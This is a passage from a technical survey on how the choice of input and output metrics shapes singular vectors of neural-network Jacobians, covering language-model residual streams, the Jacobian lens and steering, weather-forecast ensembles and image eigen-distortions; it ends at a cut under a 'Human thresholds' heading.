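*ARO* (2026) explains that the embeddings, all the layers and the output weights have to share one rotation, because each block adds its output to the same residual stream. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the residual streams of language models, which does not change their outputs, so that the models can run with 4-bit numbers.

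An ordinary SVD is stable under rotations, so it finds the same directions in an RMSNorm transformer's residual stream under every linear change of coordinates the architecture allows. Cain's results do not carry over to this case, and Cain lists normalization layers as a limitation.

Some older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing by the length. The rotation must then leave the vector of all ones unchanged. But M may also add the same amount to every coordinate, even an amount that depends linearly on h, because LayerNorm subtracts it again. Murphy and Brostow prove that this shift has no effect on the word vectors they study, which all have mean zero.

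The shift can still change the SVD of the Jacobian between two residual vectors, because the skip connections carry the mean and the dot product includes it. Subtracting the mean at both ends before computing the SVD prevents this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a similar step to rewrite LayerNorm as mean subtraction followed by RMSNorm.

Some methods that researchers might combine with an SVD are not stable even under rotations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis, which is used to decide how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles the values within each coordinate and keeps the components whose variance exceeds a threshold computed from the shuffled data. A rotation preserves the variances of the components but changes those of the individual coordinates,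 so it changes the threshold.

Karasan rotated five language models and used parallel analysis to judge whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Results from the original and rotated models disagreed at a median rate of 79% on the number of components and 26% on the final decision. Rerunning the analysis with a new random seed changed none of 1,200 decisions. Rotation could also change the number of singular vectors a researcher keeps when using parallel analysis to choose that number.

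### Layers that keep more freedom

The restriction applies to the residual stream, but other parts of the same transformer can allow many more coordinate changes. Each attention head computes queries q = W_Q x and keys k = W_K x, and how much one position attends to another depends on them only through the products q^T k. Yao, Li and Liu point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ^(-T)W_K preserves every such product, for any invertible Λ. For example, Λ could multiply one query coordinate by 100, with the matching key coordinate divided by 100. The residual stream stays the same, but a Euclidean SVD of the map from the residual stream to the keys can give entirely different directions.

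Many language models also rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the position in the text. Yao and colleagues show that this generally restricts Λ to rotating and scaling each pair separately. A head with 128 coordinates still has 64 independent scales, so its lengths and angles remain arbitrary.

They also show how to choose a better metric for the keys. Let Ω be the average of qq^T over the queries that occur in practice, and measure the squared distance between two keys as

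(k₁ − k₂)^T Ω (k₁ − k₂).

This is the mean squared change in the attention score from replacing one key with the other, and it does not depend on Λ. They propose using it in KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting keys similar to others. KeyDiff compares keys by cosine similarity, so it could delete different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Ω could also serve as the output metric in an SVD of the map to the keys.

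The learned gains create a similar ambiguity just after normalization. Doubling one coordinate's gain and halving the weights that multiply that coordinate does not change the network's output. An SVD of the Jacobian with respect to the activations after the gain therefore depends on how training happened to divide the scale between gains and weights.

Networks without normalization can allow even more changes of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow examine a convolutional video network that applies ReLU after each residual addition. They prove that ReLU allows only changes of coordinates that reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. These numbers can all differ, so a Euclidean SVD could rank a channel first just because of its scale.

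Many diffusion U-Nets for image generation use group normalization, which divides each group of channels by its own standard deviation. Multiplying a whole group by 10 does not change the normalized values, and linear layers can undo the factor wherever the group bypasses normalization. Each group in the h-space of such a model can therefore probably be rescaled separately without changing the network's function. If so, the argument from normalization does not justify the Euclidean length that Park and colleagues and Haas and colleagues use there.

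### What normalization does not settle

Even in the residual stream, the argument allows more than one metric. The dot product and its multiples are the only fixed inner products that stay the same under every rotation. But a metric computed from the data or the network can rotate along with the coordinates, as the inverse covariance of the activations does. An SVD with this inverse covariance as its input metric is as stable under rotation as one with the dot product, although it can find different directions.

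Normalization gives Euclidean length a definite meaning. To first order, a small step v changes n(h) by √d/|h| times the part of v at right angles to h. Two steps of equal length at right angles to h therefore move the normalized vector equally far, and a step along h does not move it. But we cannot infer from this how common any of these steps is in practice.

Activations in real models vary much more in some directions than in others. In the late layers of 7 of 17 language models, Murphy and Brostow found at least one coordinate whose variance was more than ten times the median. Measured in standard deviations, a unit step along such a coordinate is less than a third as large as a unit step along a coordinate of median variance. Euclidean length treats the two steps as equal, which is reasonable for asking how the network responds to a vector of fixed length, but less so for asking which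 ordinary variations in its activations matter most.

The argument depends on the architecture as well as the function. One could multiply the residual vector by an invertible matrix, copy the result, and apply the inverse matrix to the copy before normalizing it. This different architecture would compute the same outputs with other hidden coordinates. Murphy and Brostow's theorem concerns networks in which the normalization acts directly on the stored residual vector.

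### Rotations between separately trained models

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model a researcher has. But they argue that a geometric finding needs to hold across random seeds and training runs before anyone applies it more generally. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that such findings would hold, because transformers of the same architecture learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Murphy and Brostow tested a related idea on models from different families.

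For each word, they computed the gradient of the word's score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over many texts. They fitted a rotation between two models' gradients on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. When the models had different widths, the rotation acted on a matched subspace. They added each rotated vector to the receiving model's residual stream and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They compared these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own vector.

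The table gives the average rank correlation between the profiles over 56 directed pairs from 17 models. The best linear map could stretch and shear as well as rotate. The rescaled rotation whitened each model's word vectors using their own covariance, rotated them, and then restored the receiving model's covariance.

| Map between models | Halfway through the layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
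| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rescaled rotation | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation achieved 92% of the best linear map's correlation, while rotations fitted to shuffled words achieved none of it. Halfway through the layers, the rotation was better than the best linear map at promoting the intended word, making it the model's top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7%.

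This is good evidence that Euclidean angles capture something that different language models share. If the rotation were exact, the singular vectors of the two matrices of word gradients would be the same apart from that rotation. The fit is approximate, and singular vectors with similar singular values can mix even when the fit is good. The experiment also averaged the gradients over texts, so it does not test the Jacobian at any single input.

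The rescaled rotation closes most of the remaining gap, which suggests that the models differ mainly in how they scale their axes. Another of Murphy and Brostow's comparisons supports using the covariance. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same words, on a scale where unrelated arrangements average 0 and matching ones score 1. With Euclidean angles between the gradients, late layers scored 0.78. Weighting the gradients by the covariance of the activations, which corresponds to using the inverse covariance for displacements, raised the score to 0.91. The weighted measure does not depend on the coordinates. The greater agreement between models is a reason to try the inverse covariance as an input metric, though it does not prove greater importance.

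A rotation can also achieve most of the best linear map's effect when the two models match poorly. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, the rotation had about 85% of the best linear map's effect, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

Normalization alone cannot explain why the rotations work, because it restricts the coordinates within each model but does not make two models learn related geometries. Murphy and Brostow trained image classifiers with an elementwise function, Dynamic Tanh, in place of LayerNorm, and the rotation still achieved at least as large a share of the best linear map's effect. Dynamic Tanh allows the coordinates only to be reordered, flipped in sign, and scaled by a common factor. These changes also preserve angles, so the test does not show what happens when an architecture allows coordinates to be scaled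 unequally.

The channels of the ReLU video network could have had very different scales without any change in the network's outputs. But when Murphy and Brostow used a rotation to map its vectors into five video transformers, four of the five gave the intended action as their top prediction on 57% to 98% of clips. Training therefore seems to have kept the scales similar enough for a rotation to work.

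## Singular vectors of language-model Jacobians

The word gradients that Murphy and Brostow compared between models come from a Jacobian that other researchers have studied in more detail. This Jacobian describes how a small change in the residual stream at a middle layer changes the residual stream at the final layer. The argument from normalization applies at both layers, so in most current models an ordinary SVD of this Jacobian does not depend on arbitrary coordinates. The SVD can still rank directions misleadingly, because two equally long changes in the final residual stream can have very different effects on the words the model predicts.

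### Token vectors and singular vectors

A change at one position in a text can affect the final layer at that position and every later one, so there is a separate Jacobian for each pair of positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The averaging is meant to keep what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say and remove effects specific to one text.

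The averaged Jacobian J is the core of a method called the Jacobian lens. To read an activation h, the lens computes

softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's final normalization and W is the unembedding matrix, which turns a residual vector into a score (logit) for each token. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and "orange" was the top token across a range of layers.

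Each token also has its own vector, the matching row of WJ. Apart from the final normalization, this is the average gradient of the token's score with respect to the residual stream. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show how these vectors relate to the SVD of J. If w is the token's row of W, its vector is

J^T w = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ^T w) vᵢ.

A token vector is a linear combination of right singular vectors. For example, the Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has right singular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Tokens with w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) have token vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), neither of which is a singular vector.

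Singular vectors require both an input metric and an output metric. A token vector requires no output metric, because the token's score is a single number, and it requires an input metric only when someone adds it to an activation.

The interventions with the Jacobian lens tested token vectors. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports. They then swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for the chosen item and another item, leaving the component orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. This is strong evidence that the token vectors affect the model's output, with Euclidean length as the input metric. The experiment did not test whether an individual singular vector has an interpretable effect, because each token vector mixes many singular vectors.

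### Three output metrics for Gemma

A 2026 analysis, perhaps 30% complete by its author's estimate, looks for such effects directly in the language model Gemma-4-31B and shows how much the output metric can matter. It computes averaged Jacobians for the model's layers and steers the model along some of the leading directions, using a Euclidean input metric throughout.

Gemma's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens and its residual stream has about 5,000 dimensions, so computing the Jacobian up to the final hidden state and then multiplying it by fixed matrices takes much less computation than computing the Jacobian of the logits. But between the hidden state and the logits, the final normalization multiplies each channel by a learned gain, and some of Gemma's gains are about 30 times smaller than others.

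Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of these gains and p the vector of output probabilities. The table gives the output metric for three ways of measuring an effect. It leaves out the other part of the final normalization, which rescales the hidden state and removes changes parallel to it.

| Effect measured by | G_out | What the leading directions did |
|---|---|---|
| Length in the final hidden state | I | Dominated the total, but steering along them did little |
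| Length in the logits | Γ W^T W Γ | In early layers, slightly raised a huge number of tokens |
| Local KL divergence | Γ W^T (diag(p) − pp^T) W Γ | In a middle layer, changed the style and setting of the text |

In the final hidden state, a few directions accounted for nearly all the measured effect. The gains can cause this. For example, suppose one input direction moves a channel with a gain of 1/30 by 10 units, and another moves a channel with a gain of 1 by 1 unit. The first effect is ten times as long as the second in the hidden state, but only a third as long after the gains are applied. Comparisons between Gemma's layers also looked wrong without the gains, but much more reasonable when the author included them or removed the eight most dominant channels.

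The normalization argument does not prevent this error, because the gains are applied after the hidden state is normalized. Measuring length in the logits corrects for the gains but gives every token equal weight. Apart from any shift shared by all logits, this measure is proportional to the local KL divergence that would result if all tokens were equally likely. The author found that the top directions in early layers slightly raised the logits of a vast number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the text corpus used for the analysis.

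Real predictions are far from uniform. Suppose one change adds 0.1 to the logits of 100,000 tokens whose combined probability is 0.001, and another adds 2 to the logit of a single token with probability 0.5. Their Euclidean lengths in the logits are about 32 and 2. Under the Fisher metric (justified in the section on pullback metrics), their lengths are about 0.003 and 1, so the second change is now the longer one.

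The author therefore switched to local KL divergence. It depends on p, and therefore on the context, and a few outliers dominated its average. To reduce their influence, the author averaged its square root, which is proportional to the probability-weighted standard deviation of the logit changes. An average of such lengths generally does not come from any single inner product, so the resulting directions are not strictly singular vectors. The author found them by numerical optimization. Three different starting points nearly always led to almost the same directions, with close to perfect agreement in the middle layers.

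Steering along the top two directions at layer 30 changed the model's style and subject matter. Steering one way along the first direction led the model to use British spellings and write more about people and their experiences, while steering the other way led it to use business language. Given the opening of an article about an English village, the model wrote about a manor and its lords when steered the first way, and about new homes and businesses when steered the other way. The second direction ran from academic or legal language to childlike language. With strong steering towards the childlike end, the model's tenancy agreement banned pets "no matter how cute they are".

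These interventions are more direct evidence than a list of associated tokens, but they are selected examples, with no count of how often each effect occurred and no comparison with random directions of the same length. They are better evidence that the KL directions have recognizable effects than that these directions are the most important in the layer.

### What the metrics imply about early layers

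The author also questions a result about early layers. The Jacobian-lens researchers compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of tokens have similar vectors in both layers. In Claude, roughly the first third of the layers formed a block with similar geometry, and their token vectors lay mostly in a small subspace. Gemma had a similar block, ending around layer 25. The author concludes that the similarity between Gemma's early layers is an artefact of the metric, and expects the same of Claude, but could not check.

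This explanation is plausible because both the CKA comparison and the dimension count give every vocabulary token equal weight. If the early layers' vectors mostly raise or lower the scores of rare tokens together, the layers could look alike without having similar effects on ordinary text. Repeating both calculations with tokens weighted by their probabilities would test this.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also leaves open whether the early result is an artefact, but for another reason. Early layers are far from the output, so an averaged Jacobian may not capture what they contain. In an experiment that did not use the lens, the researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about 38% of the way through the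 network it switched abruptly. So something probably changes around that depth, even if the apparent similarity among the earlier layers comes from the choice of metric.

### What averaging favours

Averaging Jacobians can change their singular vectors under any pair of metrics. If the Jacobian is diag(3, 1) for one text and diag(1, 3) for another, each has a clear top direction, but their average, diag(2, 2), has none. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models, from a middle layer to the last layer one token ahead. To show how the average can differ from the individual matrices, they plot in two dimensions the singular values and the spaces spanned by the leading 100 singular vectors.

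They also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a unit input change v, the length of Jv is the product of three numbers:

- The magnitude is the average length of the effect, over all texts and all gaps between the two positions.
- The lag coherence is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging the effect over later positions.
- The context coherence is the fraction of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

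The denominators cancel, so this equation always holds. The first right singular vector of the averaged Jacobian is the unit vector with the largest product. For example, if a direction has the effect (3, 0) in half of all texts and (−3, 0) in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the averaged Jacobian ranks it below a direction that always has the effect (1, 0).

Averaging the pullback metric J^T G_out J instead, as Zahm and colleagues did for their simulation, would rank the first direction higher, because squaring removes the sign. The averaged Jacobian is better for finding a steering vector that does the same thing in every text, while the averaged pullback is better for finding directions with large effects of any kind.

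Ostrow and colleagues use the Euclidean norm (2-norm) for both the input change and its effects, and note that other norms would be reasonable. The choice of output norm can greatly change an effect's coherence as well as its magnitude. Suppose a direction has the effect (1, 10) in half of all texts and (1, −10) in the rest. Its context coherence is 0.10. If the second channel passes through a gain of 1/30, as some channels do in Gemma, the coherence rises to 0.95. A direction whose effect on the hidden state seems inconsistent may therefore have a nearly constant effect on the logits.

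They tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. In one experiment, the variables differed in how long they persisted, which changed the magnitude of their effects. In another, they moved around the ring at different speeds. A variable that moves halfway around the ring at each step reverses its effect, so its effects largely cancel in the average. The singular vectors corresponded to the variables in the predicted order in every training run of the first experiment. In the second, they did so in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. These tests compared directions with the hidden variables but did not steer the models along them, and the theory's predictions have not been tested similarly in a large language model.

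#### Large effects and common variation

Activations can vary little along a direction even if its singular value is large. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example in which the averaged Jacobian responds only to the first of two coordinates, so its top singular direction lies along that coordinate. If the activations have variance β along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, this direction explains β/(1 + β) of the total variance. Changing β can bring this fraction close to zero or one without changing the Jacobian.

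The result depends on measuring the inputs by Euclidean length. If the input metric were the inverse covariance of the activations, the singular value in the example would be proportional to √β, so it would decrease with the variance along the first coordinate. The example helps explain why sparse combinations of token vectors account for at most about 10% of the variance in Claude's activations even though the token vectors strongly affect its answers.

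#### Which positions dominate the average

Positions also contribute unevenly to the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines the "energy" of a Jacobian as its squared size and reports that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total energy. Many of these pairs consist of a position and either itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. Averaging only the 10% to 20% of positions with the highest energy made the lens significantly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

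However, energy, the sum of the squared singular values, depends on both the input and output metrics. If it is measured with Euclidean length in the final hidden state, channels with small gains could inflate it. Measuring it in the logits or with KL divergence might select different positions.

Yan and colleagues also interpret the averaged Jacobian statistically. If the activations are Gaussian, it equals the least-squares matrix for predicting the average later final state from the current activation. The singular vectors of this matrix depend on the choice of output metric, although the matrix itself does not. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values, so the equality may be a poor approximation.

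### Detached Jacobians

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) avoids averaging by computing matrices that reproduce the model's output embedding for one text, with a relative error of about one part in a million. It treats the normalization factors, attention weights and nonlinear parts of the activation functions as constants, fixed at their values for that text, so the rest of the computation is linear. Differentiating it gives a "detached" Jacobian for each input token. Multiplying each Jacobian by its token's input embedding and adding the results gives the output embedding.

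A detached Jacobian differs from the derivative of the original function. For example, x³ can be written as x² times x. At x = 2, fixing the factor x² at 4 gives a slope of 4, which reproduces the output because 4 × 2 = 8. The actual derivative is 12, because a change in x also changes the factor. The detached Jacobian therefore describes one way to assemble the output from the input, rather than how the output responds to a small change in the input.

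Golden applied an SVD to these matrices, using Euclidean length for both the input and output embeddings, and found that a few singular values dominate. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", many leading left singular vectors were closest to plausible next tokens or related words, such as "most" and "bridge". Right singular vectors were often closest to words in the text, though some had no clear connection to it.

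The accurate reconstruction does not validate these individual directions, because it only requires the matrices to give the right output for one input. A matrix with a single nonzero singular value could do that too. The dominance of a few singular values is also not enough to show that their vectors produce the prediction, since a large singular value contributes little to the output if the input embedding is nearly orthogonal to its right singular vector.

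Golden did try steering Qwen 3 8B, but with an entire detached Jacobian, taken from an intermediate layer while the model processed "The Golden Gate". Applying this matrix to the prompt "Here is a painting of the" led the model to write about the Golden Gate Bridge. This pilot experiment shows that the matrix carries information about the bridge, but not which singular vectors carry it.

### The Fisher pullback as a cost of steering

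The KL measurements in Gemma used the Fisher metric to find directions with large effects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use the same kind of pullback to avoid unwanted effects. At a middle layer it is

G = J^T H J,

where H is the Fisher metric on the final representation and J is the Jacobian for one text, without averaging. They computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, an older language model whose residual stream has 768 numbers, using 100 contexts at each of four layers.

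The median distance from G to the nearest multiple of the identity, relative to the size of G, was between 0.978 and 0.996 at every layer. For comparison, the distance would be 0.71 if half of the directions had equal effects and the rest had none. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions share most of the effect, rose from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11.

Wang and colleagues describe this as strongly non-Euclidean geometry. The figures show that GPT-2 responds very unequally to changes in different input directions when the input metric is Euclidean and the output metric is Fisher. We would therefore expect a pronounced top singular direction, but the figures do not establish whether Euclidean length is the right way to compare input changes.

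In their steering experiments, Wang and colleagues chose a grammatical change, such as making "runs" more likely than "run", and looked for the activation change that achieved it while disturbing other predictions least. This direction is G^(-1) q, where G is the pullback metric and q is the gradient of a score for the grammatical change. The score is a function with one output, and G serves as its input metric. The experiments therefore test G as a measure of how much steering disturbs other predictions, but they do not test its eigenvectors. In practice, Wang and colleagues use damping to invert G, so some dependence on Euclidean length remains.

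They then replaced G with the identity and compared the two methods at the same amount of grammatical change. With the identity, the unintended change in GPT-2's other predictions was typically 1.30 times as large as with G. The ratio was 1.79 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in those of Qwen3-8B. In the deepest layers tested in these two larger models, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some advantage for G was likely, because the method that uses it minimizes a quantity closely related to the one used for scoring. But the changes were large enough to alter the model's predictions substantially, so a local approximation could have failed.

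## Singular vectors checked against forecast errors and human vision

Most of the tests so far evaluated a metric by quantities computed from the network itself, or by whether an edited image or text looked right. Weather forecasters and vision researchers also have outside evidence. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that followed, and vision researchers can measure how large a change to an image must be before people notice it.

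### The errors that grow fastest

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, called the analysis, which combines new observations with an earlier forecast. The analysis always contains errors. If M is the Jacobian of the forecast model over a fixed period, such as two days, a small analysis error v becomes a forecast error of about Mv. The leading right singular vectors of M are the errors that grow most, and the corresponding left singular vectors are the patterns they grow into.

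Forecasting centres use these vectors to build ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Random changes to the starting state often produce too little spread. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, Palmer (2018) recalls that when a colleague at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) added random noise to the starting state, the model damped it.

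The forecast model also has about a billion variables, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), so 50 random changes could easily miss the directions in which errors grow. A small spread could then mean either that the weather was predictable or that the ensemble had missed those directions.

Palmer turned to singular vectors after a puzzling result with eigenvectors. In a simple atmospheric model, small disturbances grew much faster in one large-scale flow pattern than in its opposite, but the pattern with faster growth had the smaller leading eigenvalue. This happened because the eigenvectors were far from orthogonal, so a combination of them could grow for a few days even if each one decayed. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), discussed earlier, behaves similarly.

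### A norm for wind, temperature and pressure

The state of the atmosphere includes wind in metres per second, temperature in kelvins and pressure in pascals. Adding the squares of these numbers would give a meaningless total that changed with the units, so forecasters have to choose a norm explicitly. The usual choice is total energy. For changes u and v in the two horizontal wind components, T in temperature and ln p_s in the logarithm of surface pressure, the squared length is

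½ ∫∫ (u² + v² + (c_p/T_r) T²) dS dp + ½ R T_r p_r ∫ (ln p_s)² dS.

The integrals run over the Earth's surface S and over pressure p, the vertical coordinate. The constants c_p and R are the heat capacity and gas constant of dry air, and T_r and p_r are a reference temperature and pressure. With ECMWF's values of 300 K and 800 hPa, warming the air by one kelvin counts as much as changing the wind by about 1.8 metres per second. A change of 1 hPa in surface pressure counts as much as a wind change of about 0.3 metres per second through the whole depth of the atmosphere.

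The physics does not fully determine this norm. ECMWF can add a humidity term whose weight the user sets, and its software offers other norms for the starting errors. One measures enstrophy, the square of the air's vorticity, or local spin. Another measures the squared stream function, whose slope gives the rotating part of the wind.

These norms weight large and small patterns differently. At a given wind speed, a pattern with a quarter of the wavelength has four times the vorticity and a quarter of the stream function. Suppose a fine pattern grows from a wavelength of 500 km to 2,000 km and its wind speed triples, while a coarse pattern stays at 2,000 km and its wind speed doubles. The table gives the growth of each pattern, measured with the same norm at the start and the end.

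| Norm | Fine pattern | Coarse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 3 | 2 |
| Enstrophy | 0.75 | 2 |
| Squared stream function | 12 | 2 |

The fine pattern grows most under the energy norm but shrinks under the enstrophy norm. Palmer reports a similar difference in real forecast models. Singular vectors from the energy norm typically start smaller than ordinary weather systems and grow to that size or larger, but those from the enstrophy norm do not.

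### Analysis errors as the input metric

Forecasters can choose between these norms according to which analysis errors are likely. If P is the covariance matrix of the analysis errors, the natural input metric is P^(-1). When the errors are Gaussian, those of equal length under this metric are equally probable. This is the inverse covariance metric discussed earlier, but it uses the covariance of errors in the state instead of the covariance of the states.

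With this choice, the singular vectors also predict something measurable. They satisfy

M^T G_out M v = σ² P^(-1) v.

Multiplying both sides by MP gives

(M P M^T) G_out (Mv) = σ² (Mv).

M P M^T is the covariance of the forecast errors if the model is perfect and the errors stay small. When G_out is the identity, the patterns Mv are therefore the principal components of these errors, and σ² is the variance along each one.

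For example, suppose one kind of error grows fivefold but has a typical starting size of 0.2, because observations constrain it well. Another kind doubles but has a typical starting size of 1. Their typical sizes in the forecast will be 1 and 2. Ranked by growth in Euclidean length, the first error comes first, but the second contributes more to the forecast error.

Palmer, Buizza and colleagues (1998), in *Singular vectors, metrics, and adaptive observations*, proposed using singular vectors to choose where to make extra observations, for instance with unmanned aircraft. An extra observation helps most where the analysis is uncertain and its errors will grow, so forecasters using a metric that ignores the existing observations could send the aircraft to the wrong place.

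ECMWF's documentation gives a formula for the metric:

P^(-1) = B^(-1) + H^T R^(-1) H.

Here B is the covariance of errors in the earlier forecast, R is the covariance of errors in the observations, and H maps a state of the atmosphere to the values the instruments should record. The second term is a pullback metric, with R^(-1) as its output metric. If the earlier forecast of some quantity has an error variance of 4 and a direct observation has an error variance of 1, the sum is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the analysis has an error variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The formula requires the forecast errors to be uncorrelated with the observation errors.

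Using the analysis-error metric, P^(-1), takes much more computation than using total energy, which has a diagonal matrix. Palmer cites several studies, including one by Palmer, Buizza and colleagues, that found total energy to be a good approximation to the analysis-error metric, and ECMWF still uses it.

The American forecasting centre NCEP adopted a different method in the same period. It produced "breeding vectors" by letting a random disturbance grow in the model, scaling it down, and repeating the process. Supporters of the method argued that its results, unlike singular vectors, do not depend on a metric. Palmer considers singular vectors' dependence on a metric a strength, because it allows the calculation to include what is known about analysis errors. New observations correct large-scale errors well but leave very small-scale ones almost unchanged, and scaling down a disturbance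 does not reproduce this difference.

### The effect on ensemble spread

ECMWF has used singular vectors in its ensemble forecasts since 1992. It now computes the 50 leading vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, over 48 hours and at a much coarser resolution than the forecast. It adds five for each of several regions with tropical storms. Each of the 50 ensemble members starts with its own random combination of these vectors.

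Since 2010, ECMWF has also altered the starting states using an ensemble of analyses, each made with slightly altered observations. When it introduced this method, it reduced the amplitude of the singular vectors by 10% to keep the spread at the right level.

In a reliable ensemble, the spread matches the typical error of the ensemble's average. Palmer shows that the two matched closely in ECMWF's ensemble in 2016 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a common measure of the large-scale flow. The British and American ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, had too little spread. When ECMWF removed the singular vectors from its ensemble but kept the altered analyses, the spread also became much too small.

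The removal experiment is good evidence that the ensemble needs these fast-growing changes, but weaker evidence for the choice of norm. ECMWF chooses the amplitude of the singular vectors by experiment to get the right spread, so the good match partly results from tuning. The experiment also did not test equally well-tuned vectors from another norm.

ECMWF's documentation cites more specific evidence. Earlier studies calculated which changes to the starting state would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast, and found that these changes lay largely in the space of the leading singular vectors. But some overlap is inevitable. If e is the forecast error, the calculated change is proportional to

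G_in^(-1) M^T G_out e = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ^T G_out e) vᵢ.

The factor σᵢ gives more weight to the leading vectors even if e is random. A more demanding test would measure the variance of many real forecast errors along each evolved singular vector and compare it with the predicted σᵢ². If the two agreed more closely with P^(-1) than with another input metric, that would directly support the analysis-error metric.

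A few leading singular vectors may not be enough to predict forecast uncertainty, even when the input metric is correct. Jewson, Ambaum and Ziehmann (2018), in *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty*, simulated a system with two variables whose starting errors were equally large in every direction, so the dot product was the right metric. An ensemble built from both singular vectors reproduced the changes in forecast uncertainty almost perfectly. With only the first vector, the predicted uncertainty still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the actual uncertainty, but it varied about 20% too much from day to day, even after they corrected its average level.

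### Singular vectors of a machine-learned forecast

The standard calculation needs extra versions of the forecast model to compute Mv and M^T w, and these take a lot of work to write and maintain. Automatic differentiation can supply both products for a neural network. But Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, use a method that needs only ordinary forecasts and therefore works with either kind of model. (They developed it earlier in *Krylov Methods for Adjoint-Free Singular Vector Based Perturbations in Dynamical Systems* (2022).) They applied it to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei that predicts the weather 24 hours ahead in one step. The procedure is as follows:

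1. Create eight patterns of random noise and make them orthogonal.
2. Add each pattern to the starting state, run the 24-hour forecast, and subtract the unperturbed forecast.
3. Remove from each difference the parts that lie along earlier patterns, and record the sizes of those parts in a small matrix H.
4. Use what remains, rescaled, as the next eight patterns, and repeat until there are 96.
5. Compute the SVD of H, and use its right singular vectors to combine the 96 patterns.

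The patterns covered wind and temperature north of 35°N, about 13 million numbers in total. Winkler and Denhard defined lengths and angles with the total-energy norm but left out surface pressure because it contributes little. To use this norm with the dot product, they multiplied each variable by a constant before the calculation and divided by it afterwards.

They also gave every grid point equal weight, which makes the norm depend on the grid. Pangu-Weather's grid is evenly spaced in latitude and longitude, so its cells at 75°N have only about half the area of those at 60°N. A disturbance that moved from 60°N to 75°N without changing its size or strength would cover about twice as many grid points, and its squared length would roughly double. Both of the singular vectors they examined in detail have a wind pattern near 75°N, so the calculation would be worth repeating with each grid point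 weighted by the area of its cell.

Winkler and Denhard ran the method every day from December 2024 to February 2025. Pangu-Weather strongly damped random noise in its first step, and the noise took about four days to return to its original size, but the singular vectors grew from the start. Their temperature changes were mostly near the ground and their wind changes mostly in the jet streams. In a separate global run, the singular vectors disappeared from the tropics and concentrated in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres.

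These are clearly better starting changes than random noise, but they may not be close to Pangu-Weather's true leading singular vectors. After the first round, the method searches only among patterns that the model has produced as output. This works well for finding eigenvectors, but the errors that grow fastest can look different from the patterns they grow into. ECMWF's singular vectors usually start at small scales, whereas Winkler and Denhard's were already large and looked much like random noise after two days of forecasting. A useful control would be to scale down that two-day-old noise and see whether it grows just as fast.

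The experiment also measured growth only within Pangu-Weather. Winkler and Denhard cite evidence that the model does not amplify very small disturbances as conventional forecast models do, so the errors that grow in it may differ from those that grow in the atmosphere. They left building an ensemble to later work, so there is no ensemble spread to compare with real forecast errors.

### The most and least noticeable changes to an image

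Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested whether networks are sensitive to the same changes to an image as people are. They assumed that each network response has independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. The Fisher metric on images is then J^T J, up to a constant, where J is the Jacobian from pixels to responses.

This gives a prediction about human vision. For a change in the direction of a unit vector u, the smallest amplitude that an observer can reliably detect is at least

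β √(u^T (J^T J)^(-1) u),

where β depends on the amount of noise. Along a right singular vector with singular value σ, this equals β/σ. The model therefore predicts that the first singular vector is the most noticeable change of its length and the last is the least noticeable. Berardino and colleagues call these two vectors eigen-distortions. "Length" here is Euclidean length in pixels, so the dot product is the metric on both the pixels and the responses.

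They found the most noticeable change by power iteration on J^T J. For the least noticeable one, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal and repeated the iteration, which then converges to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

#### Human thresholds

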